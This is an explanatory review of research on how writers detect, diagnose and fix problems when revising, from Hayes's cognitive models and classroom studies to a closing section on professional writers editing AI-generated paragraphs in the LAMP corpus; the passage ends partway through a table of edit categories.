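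An experienced reviser can recognise a piece of prose in a similar way. Suppose a paragraph in the handout covers the history of the athletics department, the new gym and the coach's hopes for the season, and gives the date of the tryouts at the end. A novice may see eight correct sentences and feel vaguely bored. The expert recognises the common pattern of putting information in the order it came to mind, and moves the date to the top. Flower and colleagues say that novices lack this ability to see a problem "as a meaningful, familiar pattern".

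Chess players find out about their mistakes more reliably than revisers do, because a master who misjudges a position will probably lose the game. Revisers may never hear from the readers of a paragraph they misjudged, and can go on making the same diagnosis for years. Rita, the freshman in Sommers's case study, carried a diagnosis over from her earlier essays in much the same way.

### Later versions of the model

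Roussey and colleagues thought that the 1987 model left out an important part of revision. Its sequence of steps runs once for each correction, but a reviser makes many corrections to the same text, and these affect one another. If the reviser of the coach's letter cuts the paragraph about scholarships, a later "as I said above" no longer refers to anything. Moving a paragraph can leave an abbreviation without its explanation. A reviser needs to keep track of these effects and decide in what order to make the corrections.

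In 1996 Hayes published a new framework that gives this kind of control a larger role. Kobayashi and Rinnert describe its main addition as a task schema, which selects the processes a revision needs and determines their order. The three basic processes are text processing (which includes critical reading), reflection and text production. The framework treats revision as a combination of these, instead of a separate ability with its own fixed steps. Someone preparing the coach's letter for print might mostly read and correct, while someone turning it into a handout would also have to reflect on what to include.

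The 1996 framework also accounts for the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. The psychologist Alan Baddeley's influential 1986 model of working memory has separate stores for sounds and for visual and spatial information, and a central executive that directs attention. The limits of working memory help explain why novices struggle with rewriting, while experts, who do more of the routine work automatically, have attention left for the reader.

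Becker reports that Huub van den Bergh and Gert Rijlaarsdam added timing to the account of writing, first in 1994 and again in 1999. In their model, activities such as rereading or generating ideas can occur at any point, and researchers should record when each one happens. Timing matters for both of the 1986 rules. If an expert overlooks a fault after discovering that the letter addresses the wrong audience, they may have stopped looking for faults, so that oversight means something different from an earlier one.

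Other psychologists reworked the 1986 model in the mid-1990s to include metacognition, a person's understanding and control of their own thinking. They separated it from the reviser's knowledge and strategies, and from the demands of the text and situation. This separation helps explain failures of detection, because a reader may know what an ambiguous pronoun is and still not notice that they have guessed who "she" refers to. The psychologists also reviewed the research since 1980 and found clear results on every part of their model, but concluded that no part had been studied fully.

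Hayes renamed "revise" as "repairing" in 2004, and he also came to think that his early work had neglected motivation. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, a later review of his models, he writes that the early model did not address motivation at all, and that researchers have yet to combine it adequately with cognitive processes. One of his examples is a 1990 study in which students admitted to a college as "basic" writers engaged much less in an activity meant to improve their writing.

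Motivation may also have affected the results for the coach's letter. Revising was part of the professional writers' job, so they may have found it more natural than the students did to take a stranger's handout seriously.

### One letter, written by someone else

Think-aloud studies produce long transcripts, so researchers usually study only a few people, and one person can change a percentage considerably. If five experts each read a letter with twenty planted problems, there are a hundred chances to detect one, but an expert who worked almost silently and detected 10 percent instead of 70 would still lower the group's average by 12 points. The 58 percent is therefore a rough figure. The finding that experts removed more problems than they detected is less doubtful, because a difference of 33 points would remain even with a fair amount of such variation.

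The larger dolphin experiment supports the general claim that experience matters. Roussey and colleagues measured each revised text's distance from the intended version, which was 0.50 for the faulty text. The better-educated adults reduced the distance to 0.10 for both kinds of text, while the other adults reached only 0.32 for the narrative and 0.36 for the description. But the researchers had chosen a standard arrangement for these texts in advance. Most real drafts have several good versions, so the distance from any one of them would mean little.

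Because the study used a single letter, its results also depend on the letter's subject and on the assignment. A writer who knows college sports has less to work out and more attention left for revising, whatever their skill as a reviser. Asking people to turn a letter into a handout encourages them to start again. If the researchers had asked for a corrected version of the letter, the experts would probably have kept more of its sentences. They might then have detected more of the planted problems and removed fewer by accident.

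The revisers worked on a letter someone else had written, which makes the comparison fair but the task unusual. Kobayashi and Rinnert used texts with planted problems in their own study, and say this let them control the topic and the types of problem and compare groups on an equal basis. They also warn that results from such texts should be interpreted with caution. Writers revising their own essays know what they meant to say, and may read that meaning into sentences that don't express it.

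The students might well have done worse with their own writing. Greene (1992), in *Empowerment and the Problem Identification and Resolution Strategies of Basic Writers*, cites research by Bartlett in which inexperienced writers found it easier to revise their peers' texts because they could not get enough distance from their own. Working on the coach's letter spared the students that difficulty, but they had to infer a stranger's intentions.

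Greene's own study more seriously challenges the idea that novices can't see global problems. She worked with three students, whom she calls Marie, Carol and Diana, in a first-level writing course at Medgar Evers College in New York. All three had scored below the minimum standard on the university's writing exam. After a practice session, they spent two weekly sessions on their own essays and two on essays by students from outside their class. Greene concluded that they could evaluate rhetorical problems as well as surface ones, in both their own and their peers' writing.

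Greene studied only three volunteers, all her own students, so the study can show only that some basic writers can do this. The procedure also gave them a lot of help. They read each essay aloud, reread it and listed its problems, then went through it again and stopped wherever they saw one. Finally, Greene asked which parts were especially problematic. The 1986 students might also have detected more problems in the coach's letter if someone had sent them back to it three times.

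## Tests that measure detection, diagnosis and correction separately

When a student's handout still contained one of the problems planted in the coach's letter, the handout didn't show why. A student who left in an ambiguous "she" might have missed it, sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what, or understood the problem but failed to fix it. Other psychologists tested these steps separately. Some stopped children after every sentence and asked them to judge it, explain their judgement and suggest a fix. Others tested detection in one session and correction in another.

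### Compare, diagnose, operate

Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter named their 1983 procedure after three things a reviser does: compare, diagnose and operate. In Guislain's account, the writer stops composing to compare the text with what they meant to say. If the two don't match, the writer diagnoses the problem, then operates on the text by choosing a tactic and making a change. The writer may also decide that the text is fine and the intention should change. For example, a child who sets out to argue that school uniforms are cheap might write a sentence about how quickly everyone can get dressed, decide that this is the better argument, and drop the original plan.

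Scardamalia and Bereiter wanted to know whether children could revise well if they did not also have to remember when to stop and what to do next. This kind of help, which they called "procedural facilitation", gives the child a simple routine that takes little attention and leaves the writing to the child.

After every sentence, the 90 children in grades four, six and eight used ready-made evaluations and tactics, which were meant to test detection, diagnosis and correction separately. Choosing an evaluation tested detection, explaining the choice tested diagnosis, and choosing a tactic tested whether the child knew a suitable remedy.

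The younger children were weak at diagnosis and worse than the older ones at choosing a tactic that would work. Becker reports that 74 percent of the children thought the procedure made writing easier, although their revisions usually did not improve the text.

These results are consistent if each step depends on the one before, because a child can then judge their own sentences quite well and still benefit little from it. Suppose a child chooses an apt evaluation nine times in ten, follows it with an apt diagnosis five times in ten, and then makes a good change six times in ten. Only 27 percent of the attempts would succeed at every step (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6), and some of the rest might make the sentence worse.

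The experiment probably overestimates how well children detect problems, because many of them would not have reread the sentence on their own, and choosing an evaluation from a list is easier than thinking of one. It may also underestimate how well they diagnose problems, since a child can understand a fault but explain it badly to an adult. More writing practice might not improve diagnosis. Scardamalia and Bereiter thought someone might become a fluent and prolific writer "without ever developing much skill in diagnosing text problems".

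Stopping after every sentence also limits the problems a child can find. After the second sentence, nobody can tell that the fifth will repeat it or the conclusion will contradict it. The routine suits local problems, so a child who followed it perfectly could still finish with a badly organised essay.

In Bereiter and Scardamalia's other 1983 study, the sixth- and twelfth-graders who marked problems in green or red were judging finished essays rather than writing. They could apply the thirteen diagnostic cards to a sentence, a paragraph or the whole essay, which let them report global problems with cards such as "Hard to tell what the main point is". They then suggested revisions without having to carry them out, so students who wrote clumsily could still show a good diagnosis.

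According to Becker, the results confirmed that students diagnose better with this kind of support. The cards let students recognize a diagnosis instead of having to come up with one, so a reader who would not have thought of the phrase "Incomplete idea" may see at once that it fits. But the cards can also suggest problems the reader had not noticed. A student who marked a paragraph red because it was mildly boring can choose one of the thirteen reasons on the cards, even if it had nothing to do with the marking.

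Scardamalia and Bereiter also tried cue cards for planning, which they handed to students who paused while working on an essay. Some cards encouraged the students to continue with an idea, and others to reconsider it. The students reflected more, especially when the experimenter chose the cards, but again their writing did not improve.

### Not knowing and not noticing

A reviser may leave an error in a text because they do not know how to fix it, or because they know how but do not notice it while reading. In a related 1994 paper, Plumb and colleagues called these explanations the knowledge-deficit and processing-deficit hypotheses. The difference matters to a teacher because a lesson on pronouns will not help a student who understands pronouns but reads too fast to notice an incorrect one.

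Hacker (1994), in *Text Revision*, separated the two explanations by testing people twice on the same errors. They first looked for spelling, grammatical and meaning errors in a text, and in a later session they tried to correct them in exercises like those in a school workbook. The search came first because the exercises would have shown people where the errors were.

Each error then falls into one of four groups for each person.

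| | Corrected in the exercise | Not corrected in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the text | The reader knew the remedy and noticed the error | The reader noticed the error without knowing the remedy |
| Not detected in the text | The reader knew the remedy but missed the error | The reader neither noticed the error nor knew the remedy |

Hacker found that readers seldom detected grammar and meaning errors that they did not know how to correct, and that they also missed some that they did know how to correct. In a hypothetical case, a reader knows how to correct fifteen of twenty meaning errors, but detects only eight of those fifteen and none of the other five. Lack of knowledge would explain five of the twelve misses, and the other seven would be failures to notice.

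Spelling was different in that knowing how to correct a misspelling may be both necessary and sufficient for detecting it. Someone who knows how to spell "received" will notice the error in "recieved", while someone who doesn't will miss it. If so, a person who misses many misspellings needs to learn more spellings or use a dictionary, and advice to read more carefully would help little.

A second experiment tested whether answering questions about a text would help readers notice more errors. Some readers answered questions about the text's meaning, some about its surface, and some answered none. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many meaning errors as the group that didn't. The questions presumably did not teach anyone how to fix a contradiction, so the readers must already have had much of the knowledge they needed. This is good evidence for the processing explanation,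 at least for errors of meaning.

The reason the questions worked is less clear. If they had worked by making people think harder about the content, the comprehension questions should have helped more than the surface ones, but both groups did much better than the readers without questions. Perhaps any question makes readers go back to the text, and they notice the error on the second look.

The questions had no effect on the detection of spelling or grammatical errors. This makes sense for spelling, because readers were already finding the errors they knew how to fix. It is more surprising for grammar, because readers had missed errors they could correct. A reader can use the sentence "The captains of the team is available on Monday" to answer a question about who is available and when without noticing the verb. A contradiction about the day is more likely to make the question difficult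 to answer.

Hacker's finding that people rarely detect what they cannot correct seems to conflict with other studies. In Bartlett's 1982 experiment, participants detected more problems than they corrected. Kobayashi and Rinnert cite a 1995 study by Whalen and Ménard in which second-language students could sometimes identify a weakness in a text but not suggest a solution. Bereiter and Scardamalia also used red marks, which they probably would not have needed if readers always knew what was wrong.

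Part of the answer may be that correcting an error is easier in a workbook than in a draft, because the exercise tells people that something is wrong and roughly where. The kind of fault also matters. Noticing that "recieved" is misspelled is nearly the same as knowing the right spelling, but a student who notices the ambiguous "she" in the notice about seminar registration still has to find out who signs the forms. An unconvincing argument is even harder to repair once noticed, because there may be several remedies and the writer may have to do more research before any of them will work.

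### Reading one's own text

Most of these tests used texts that the readers had not written. In work from 1981 and 1982, Elsa Bartlett found that fifth-graders caught far fewer of the problems in their own texts than in texts by other children.

The likely reason is that writers already know what their text means. Readers understand a sentence partly from its words and partly from what they know. A student reading the seminar notice has to decide whether "she" is the tutor or the adviser, and may stumble. The staff member who wrote it had the adviser in mind, so the sentence makes sense to them and they see no reason to reread it. In the same way, a writer can fill in a missing word, a missing step in an argument, or the meaning of "the usual forms" without realising that it isn't on the page.

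The first step of the compare, diagnose and operate procedure depends on a difference between the text and the writer's intention. But Becker explains that Bereiter and Scardamalia themselves thought most writers read a mental version of what they had planned to write instead of the words in front of them. A writer who does this is comparing the intention with itself and will find no difference.

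Some faults don't become harder to see in this way. A writer who types "recieved" by accident knows the correct spelling and has some chance of catching the mistake, but if they believe the spelling is correct, distance from the draft won't help. A colleague will see the mistake at once because they know how to spell the word, not because the text is new to them.

A later study found a much smaller difference between children's own texts and other people's. In *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, Edmunds, Wigmore and colleagues (1997) first gave second- to fifth-graders passages containing both surface errors and errors of meaning, presented as examples of submissions to a class newspaper. The second-graders revised a third of the errors and the fourth- and fifth-graders three-quarters. Harder passages did not lead to worse revision, and errors of meaning were not especially difficult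 to detect and revise. Children who did better on a reading test that involved filling in missing words also tended to revise more errors.

In the second experiment, fifth-graders wrote a story for a class anthology, then revised both their own errors and ones the researchers had inserted. They fixed a somewhat smaller share of their own errors, but Edmunds and colleagues describe both rates as relatively high. The children who wrote the best stories also revised the most errors, particularly the inserted ones.

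The comparison is not quite fair to the children as readers of their own work. Researchers can plant many errors that a ten-year-old would never make, while the errors in a child's own story are ones the child did make, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because they didn't know better. Children could therefore catch fewer of their own errors because of gaps in knowledge as well as familiarity with the text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting the same errors in typed copies of the child's own story and a classmate's. If the child still caught fewer in their own story, familiarity would be the better explanation.

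Even then, someone else's text would not be easy for every child. Children in the early grades tend to overestimate how clear any text is, including a stranger's. They may see no need to revise confusing instructions because they believe they understand them, or that another reader would.

### Finding out what a reader understood

If writers can't read their own work as a stranger would, they might learn from someone who has tried to use it. In 1992 Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher tested this with a task that has a right answer. Writers described a set of geometric figures, and readers used the descriptions to pick out the figures from others that looked similar. Half of the writers then learned how well their readers had done, and all the writers revised their descriptions.

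The writers who received this feedback improved their descriptions more than the others did. In a second experiment, writers who had received two rounds of feedback later wrote better descriptions of a new set of figures. They had apparently learned something about readers, not just how to fix the descriptions that had failed.

This minimal feedback showed writers that a description had a problem, which is part of detection, but did not locate or diagnose the problem. A writer who learns that a reader chose the wrong figure still has to work out whether "pointing left" was ambiguous or "a sort of bird" fitted three of the choices. The college students in these experiments could evidently do some of this on their own once they knew there was a reason to try.

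Traxler and Gernsbacher went further in 1993 and had some writers do the reader's task themselves. Holliway (2002), in *Perspective-taking in Young Writer's Descriptive Writing*, reports that writers who went through the same process as their readers consistently produced the most effective descriptions. Holliway then tested the idea with 78 fifth-graders and 76 ninth-graders, who each described three tangrams, figures made by fitting flat geometric pieces together. Another 52 ninth-graders, all from advanced classes, read the descriptions and tried to find the right figures.

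A week later, all the writers learned which of their descriptions had worked. One group revised their descriptions immediately. A second group first read three descriptions by another student and rated their clarity. The third group read three such descriptions and used them to pick out the figures, as the readers had done. In the last session, everyone described three new tangrams. The table shows the average number of figures, out of three, that readers identified correctly.

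| Writers | Before any feedback | After revising | With new figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade, feedback only | 2.17 | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| Ninth grade, also rated descriptions | 2.23 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Ninth grade, also did the reader's task | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.47 |
| Fifth grade, feedback only | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.68 |
| Fifth grade, also rated descriptions | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.27 |
| Fifth grade, also did the reader's task | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.26 |

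Only the writers who did the reader's task improved by a statistically significant amount. Holliway concludes that doing this task helps young writers meet their readers' needs more than feedback or rating does. The children's comments suggest how it helps. One child, looking back at the pictures, wrote "I can't see the pictures they see", and got more ideas from other children's descriptions.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. The writers who did the reader's task scored well below the others before the groups were treated differently, so they had the most room to improve. They would probably have caught up somewhat anyway, since a group that does unusually badly once tends to do better the next time. By the end, they scored almost the same as the writers who had only rated descriptions. The ninth-graders scored 2.47 and 2.42, and the fifth-graders 2.26 and 2.27.

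The contrast with feedback alone is a little more convincing. Fifth-graders who received only feedback did better when they revised, but fell back to 1.68 when they described new figures. Perhaps they fixed some of the descriptions they knew had failed without learning what readers need in general. The children who read other children's descriptions, whether to rate them or to use them, may have learned this from the reading.

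Holliway offers another reason why the effect was clearest with new figures. People revising have the old text in front of them, and unless they can think of an alternative, "the original text will win for lack of competition", as Bereiter and Scardamalia put it. Knowing that "It looks like a goose" has misled someone does not make it easier to see the figure as something else.

### Larger faults, and the step that fails

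No single step accounts for all these results. With help, the fourth- and sixth-graders in Scardamalia and Bereiter's experiment could usually tell how good a sentence was, but they failed at diagnosis. Hacker's readers failed at detection, since they missed many errors of meaning that they had the knowledge to correct. Writers reading their own work also tend to fail at detection because they understand the text too easily, while poor spellers do so because they don't know the word.

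But nearly all the faults in these experiments were surface or local ones. A misspelling, a wrong verb or an unclear "she" is convenient to test because it takes up only a few words and judges can agree on whether a reader found it. The experiments therefore leave open whether the same explanations hold when an argument changes direction halfway through.

Kobayashi and Rinnert's study of 53 Japanese university students comes closer to answering this. Each student revised a short English text that compared either comics with novels or television with newspapers and contained twelve planted coherence problems. Five were between neighbouring sentences, such as missing information, an ambiguous reference or the wrong linking word. Four affected a paragraph, including a missing topic sentence and sentences in the wrong order. The other three affected the whole essay, including an introduction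 and conclusion that didn't agree and a new thought after the conclusion.

In Kobayashi and Rinnert's test, students underlined whatever they thought needed revising and then revised it. If they couldn't, they explained the problem. Students could therefore get credit for detecting a problem they didn't correct.

Nineteen of the students were second-year undergraduates who had never taken a writing course. Twenty-two were third-years who had taken two semesters of English writing, in which they revised each piece several times. The remaining twelve were graduate students. The graduate students averaged 35.67 on a 43-item English test. The two undergraduate groups scored about the same, averaging 28.50 without a writing course and 27.14 with one.

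The graduates revised best overall, and their advantage was greatest for problems between sentences. These were also the problems most strongly related to a student's knowledge of English. But on problems at the level of the whole essay, the undergraduates who had taken a writing course did better than those who hadn't, and nearly as well as the graduates. Their English was no better than the other undergraduates', so they can't have found these problems by knowing the language better.

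The course is the obvious explanation, but Kobayashi and Rinnert did not assign students to it at random, and those who had taken it were also about a year older. If the course did make the difference, it could have taught students what an English essay should look like, which is knowledge, or got them into the habit of checking, which is closer to attention.

Both groups of undergraduates were also told that most of the errors in grammar and vocabulary were already gone, that problems of coherence remained, and that they should consider how the sentences were related. Without these instructions, many students would have started with the grammar and might have stopped there. The students without a writing course still did worst on the problems that concerned the whole essay, so the instructions did not make up for whatever the others had learned.

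## Eight minutes of instruction in global revision

Kobayashi and Rinnert told both groups of undergraduates that the essay still had problems of coherence, so the study can't show how much difference this information made. It might have made a lot, since there are two explanations for why novices leave global problems in a draft. They may be unable to find these problems, or unable to repair them (the ability account). Or they may be able to do both reasonably well but never look, because they think of revising as tidying sentences (the task-definition account).

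Oliver's (2013) doctoral thesis on secondary-school students, *'Writing in tight spaces'*, describes a similar division in the research. Flower and Hayes, Bereiter and Scardamalia, and the psychologist Ronald Kellogg suggested that young writers may lack the mental resources to revise effectively. Sommers and others thought that composition teaching in schools gives students little support for rethinking what they have written. Hayes contributed to both sides, because he also ran the best-known test of the task-definition account.

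The test assumes that a short instruction can teach people very little, but may prompt them to use a skill they already have. For example, one sentence telling people to listen for the oboe may be enough if they know what an oboe sounds like and weren't listening for it, but it won't help if they don't know the sound.

### The lesson and its results

Wallace and Hayes gave 38 students from two entry-level college classes a text to revise. Before the students began, they gave one group eight minutes of instruction in how to revise globally and simply asked the other group to make the text better.

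The study starts from a difference in how experts and novices begin revising. Wallace and Hayes, in a passage quoted on a blog by RayS (2011, *Research*), describe expert writers who read the entire text to identify its major problems, then worked on improving the whole. Novices "began making changes immediately" and looked for local errors as they went. A novice who revises the seminar notice this way stops to correct "recieved" before reaching the last sentence, which shows most clearly that the notice addresses the wrong people.

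Judges found significantly more global revision in the instructed students' texts and rated these texts significantly higher in quality. Students who have just heard a lesson on global revision may make large changes simply to comply, which could explain the extra revision. The higher quality is harder to explain this way, since large changes made to please a teacher can make an essay worse, as Rita's did in Sommers's case study.

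Wallace and Hayes also concluded that the improvement was general and not confined to a few students. An average alone would not show this. If twenty students gain an average of one point on a ten-point scale, every student may have gained one point, or four may have gained five points each while sixteen gained nothing. In the second case, the ability account would still fit most of the group. A general improvement suggests that most of these freshmen could already revise globally to some extent.

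Eight minutes is long enough to teach a useful procedure, though too short to teach someone to organise an argument. The lesson covered how to revise globally, so it may have taught both a new idea of the task and a little method, such as reading to the end before changing anything. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The comparison group also received very little guidance. According to a research summary on Reading Rockets, an American website about teaching reading, just requiring students to revise, or to spend more time revising, won't necessarily improve their writing. Students often hear requests like "Make it better," so the comparison is realistic. But a group that spent eight minutes discussing spelling would have been a stricter comparison, because its members would have had as much attention from the experimenters as the instructed group.

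RayS wonders whether it would be enough to tell students to read their whole draft before revising. An experiment by Lucile Chanquoy, which Becker describes, gives some reason to doubt this, at least for children. Third- and fifth-graders revised both while composing and after they had finished. They made more changes after finishing, when they had the complete text and time to consider it, but most of these were surface corrections. Seeing the whole text seems to help only if the reviser has some idea of what to look for.

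The results do not show how many global problems the instructed students detected or could have named. Like the experts who rewrote the coach's letter, the students might have removed problems without noticing them.

### The students who did not gain

Five years later, Wallace, Hayes and colleagues tried the prompt on students' own writing (*Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, 1996). In their first experiment, college students revised drafts of their college application letters. Those prompted to revise globally improved their drafts more than those who were not.

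This extends the earlier result to a harder case, since writers tend to read what they meant into their own sentences. The prompt may have helped by getting students to ask what the letter would tell a stranger about them. A student who asks this may notice that the letter is three paragraphs about a swimming coach, a problem they could miss by checking only whether each sentence makes sense. But an application letter has an obvious reader and purpose, so the students may have found it easier to think globally about it than about an essay for a class.

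In the second experiment, students with low verbal SAT scores did the same task, and the prompt did not improve their revisions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that prompting may help students in entry-level writing courses, but not those in basic courses, which are for students whose writing is not yet at entry level.

The obvious interpretation is that a prompt can change what people look for but can't supply a skill they lack. To fix a global problem, a writer must look for it and be able to recognise and repair it. The invented figures below show how the same prompt could affect two writers very differently. "Success rate" is the share of problems that a writer finds and fixes among those they look for.

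| Writer | Share of global problems looked for | Success rate | Share of all global problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, without the prompt | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Stronger, with the prompt | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Weaker, without the prompt | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Weaker, with the prompt | 80% | 10% | 8% |

In this example, the prompt changes both writers' idea of the task equally. The stronger writer fixes 36 more problems in every hundred, but the weaker one fixes only six more, a gain that a small experiment could easily miss. The two accounts are therefore compatible. Writers who already have the skill may be limited by how they define the task, and other writers by their ability.

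The second experiment alone doesn't establish this. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researchers may have missed a small effect. The weaker writers may also have misunderstood the prompt, or listened to it and then gone back to correcting sentences. If they made more global changes than unprompted students of similar ability but their letters were no better, they probably lacked the skill. If they made no more global changes, the prompt probably didn't change their idea of the task.

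It is also unclear which skill the students with low SAT scores lacked. Greene's three basic writers could identify rhetorical problems when she guided them through an essay. If these students were similar, they may have been able to see that a letter was badly organised but not to reorganise it. They may also have needed more help to see the problem than a brief prompt gave them.

In an experiment Becker describes, Annie Piolat and colleagues added spelling, syntax and coherence faults to a magazine article and gave it to psychology undergraduates. Reading to find the faults took considerably more mental effort than reading to understand the article. Students who already have to work hard to understand a text may have little attention left for judging its structure, whatever instructions they are given.

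A reviser also has to judge whether a change is an improvement. In the seminar notice, someone may spot that "she" has two possible antecedents but not notice that "Please be advised that extensions are not available" is stiffer than "We can't give extensions". Someone who can locate a problem but can't judge a change has no good way to choose between two repairs, and may replace one fault with another. An instruction to look at the whole text would help this person find more problems but not make better repairs. This may be part of what happened to the basic writers with their application letters.

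Horning and Robertson, in *Basic Writers and Revision*, observe that basic writers asked to revise do something closer to editing and cleaning up. They recommend giving these students both a fuller understanding of revision and specific strategies for doing it. The 1996 results support doing both, because a new understanding alone did not seem to be enough.

### What students think revising is

Students who have too narrow an idea of revision should reveal it when they explain what they do. Debra Myhill and Susan Jones interviewed 34 pupils aged 14 to 16 at four English secondary schools for *More Than Just Error Correction* (2007). *There Needs to be a Revision in How Revision is Taught* (2014), a student paper that summarises the study, reports that most of the pupils thought of revision as something done after the writing was finished. Yet the pupils also described changing their own work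 for many reasons besides correcting errors.

Myhill, in *Children's Patterns of Composition and their Reflections on their Composing Processes*, describes the method in detail, apparently for the same project. A researcher watched each pupil write during an ordinary lesson and recorded pauses, bursts of writing and changes on a timeline. Immediately afterwards, the researcher went through the piece with the pupil, using the timeline to prompt their memory. Myhill chose this over asking pupils to think aloud, which would have made writing harder and was not normal classroom practice. The observers could not always see what a pupil had changed, so the pupils' explanations sometimes matter more than the timeline.

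In the first ten minutes, a typical pupil in Myhill's sample switched between writing and pausing about thirty times, or once every twenty seconds. High-achieving writers tended to switch more often, and low-achieving ones were more likely than the others to write in long stretches with few pauses, though Myhill treats this pattern as tentative. Frequent pauses give writers more chances to reconsider what they have written, but they may equally be pausing to plan the next sentence.

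The pupils therefore did more revising than their definition of the word covered. If a teacher tells them to "revise," they may only do a final check for errors, because that is what the word means to them, even though they had been changing their ideas ten minutes earlier. Sommers's students also had a narrow idea of revision.

But pupils can do more than correct errors and still miss global problems. *rewriting and our students* (2008), a blog post about the study, notes that Myhill and Jones distinguish editing, which fixes errors and surface problems, from rewriting, which "involves alterations to the meaning". ("Rewrite" has a different sense in the 1986 model.) A pupil can alter the meaning of a sentence by changing "angry" to "disappointed" without considering whether the whole piece works. The interviews are good evidence that teenagers do more than correct mistakes, but much weaker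 evidence that they can tell when an argument is in the wrong order.

The student paper adds an interview with one twenty-year-old at a university in New Jersey. She defined revision as finding and correcting all the mistakes in a paper, and compared it to putting on make-up. In high school, a teacher had told her to print out her work, look it over and read it to her parents. She said she hadn't listened, but even if she had, she would have had to work out for herself what to look for.

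Students may also know how to revise globally but decide that it isn't worth it. For *'Nothing too major'*, Oliver (2019) observed secondary students individually during an extended classroom task, interviewed them afterwards and analysed their texts. Their changes were mostly superficial and their definitions of revision narrow, but they did not necessarily lack the understanding or skill to do more. The able writers said they had deliberately done only what the task required, and blamed tightly prescribed assignments and limited time. Oliver argues that poor revision may be "an adaptive response to school requirements".

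Suppose a pupil has forty minutes and knows that the examiner awards marks for varied sentences and accurate spelling. Moving three paragraphs could take ten minutes and earn no marks. Leaving them where they are is sensible, but a researcher who counts the changes will record the pupil's revision as superficial.

Students may blame a lack of time because it is more comfortable than admitting they were stuck. Oliver's evidence is also strongest for the able writers, who are the most likely to have had a choice. In the thesis, Oliver adds that they saw their options as more limited than they were and set themselves unnecessary restrictions. They mistook some of their own ideas about the task for requirements.

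This makes the eight-minute lesson harder to interpret. Wallace and Hayes may have taught their freshmen that revision includes global problems, or they may have told students who already knew this that they were expected to fix such problems this time. The effect on the text would be the same, but the two explanations predict different behavior later, when nobody was asking for global revision. Students who had gained a new understanding of revision might apply it to a job application, while students who had only done what the experimenters asked would go back to doing what their teachers expected.

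### Teaching what the prompt cannot

If weaker writers lack a skill, longer teaching should help them where a prompt did not. *The Effects of Strategy Instruction with a CDO Procedure* (Sherman, 2011) tested this with 23 sixth-graders in three classes. Each class included high-, average- and low-achieving pupils and some with learning disabilities. Their teachers taught a version of Scardamalia and Bereiter's compare, diagnose and operate procedure. The pupils checked that their essay had all its essential parts, looked for places where it differed from what they had wanted to write, and made changes to address each problem.

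The teachers explained and demonstrated the strategy, had the pupils memorise it, and supported them until they could use it alone. Afterwards, the pupils made significantly more meaningful changes, and quality ratings for their revised essays doubled at every level of achievement.

This contrasts sharply with the 1996 result for basic writers. The pupils had both a list of what an essay should contain and a routine for checking it, so the teaching covered knowledge as well as task definition. But a pupil who has learned the parts of an essay will probably write a better first draft, so the final version will get a higher rating even if revision contributes nothing extra. The increase in meaningful changes is more direct evidence that the pupils also revised differently. Because there were only 23 pupils, and they were much younger than the college students, the comparison can only suggest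 that weaker writers need longer teaching.

Giving students a real audience does not seem to replace such teaching. Becker describes a project in which Angela Conner and Margaret Moulton had eighth-graders write booklets and poetry for sixth-graders, then enter a local writing competition. Contact with their readers gave the students a good reason to revise, which Oliver's able writers felt they lacked, and made them much more willing to do it. Their writing improved, but less than the teachers had hoped, and Conner and Moulton decided that they needed to teach editing and revising more actively.

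A more recent example is *Fostering Sustainable Student Revision Practices* (2024), a case study of a first-year college student whom the author calls Grace. Her teacher had assigned a revision plan, a sentence worksheet, and a reverse outline, which lists the main point of each paragraph in a finished draft. Grace found that the outline helped her see where one part of her essay "doesn't match" another. In her revision plan, she proposed swapping two paragraphs and adding one about the audience of the text she was analysing.

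A reverse outline turns a global problem into something closer to a local one. If two paragraphs three pages apart make the same point, their summaries are only a few lines apart in the outline. This could help a student who is willing to look for global problems but can't hold enough of the text in mind to find them.

Grace's case is weak evidence that the exercise works for most students. Her teacher chose her partly because she was already keen to revise, and she had started thinking carefully about her readers in high school, after classmates ridiculed her arguments. The study also has no comparison with what she would have done without the outline.

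The same article describes interviews by Bruce Ballenger and Kelly Myers with advanced undergraduates and graduate students in English. These students could talk in sophisticated ways about why revision matters, but said they had rarely learned strategies for it and felt unprepared to do it. They already had the broad idea of revision that Wallace and Hayes tried to give their freshmen, so another reminder to consider the whole text would have taught them little.

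## What writers and editors mark and change in AI prose

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the drafts used in studies of revision, and many of those drafts contained misspellings or clumsy grammar that even a novice could find. A draft by a language model (an AI system that generates text) has very few such errors. Someone who thinks of revising as correcting mistakes may find none and decide that the draft is finished, but professional writers find plenty to change. Most of their changes are to phrases and sentences, partly because of what researchers have given them to edit.

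### Seven categories of edit

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with backgrounds in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes to edit 1,057 AI-generated paragraphs. The paragraphs came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all 2024 models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, which the researchers published as the LAMP corpus (Language model Authored, Manually Polished).

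To get realistic assignments, the researchers took paragraphs from sources such as the New Yorker's fiction and the New York Times travel section, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction. One of the three models then wrote a paragraph in response. About three-quarters of the paragraphs were fiction. The prompts told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but the writers still found faults of this kind.

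The categories came from writers too. Eight of them first edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words, producing 50 labels, such as "fluff" and "show don't tell". Two of the researchers merged these into seven categories, each noticed by at least four of the eight writers. In the main study, the writers could highlight any passage and rewrite or delete it, and had to choose one category for each edit.

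The third column sorts the categories into surface, local and global problems, using the usual definitions. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not sort them by level.

| Category | Share of edits | Level | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | Local | A sky that "seemed to hover" now "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Local | A long description of a drunken friend becomes several short sentences |
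| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | Local, but may point to a global problem | An expressway's "long shadows over the desolate landscape" become "a long shadow" |
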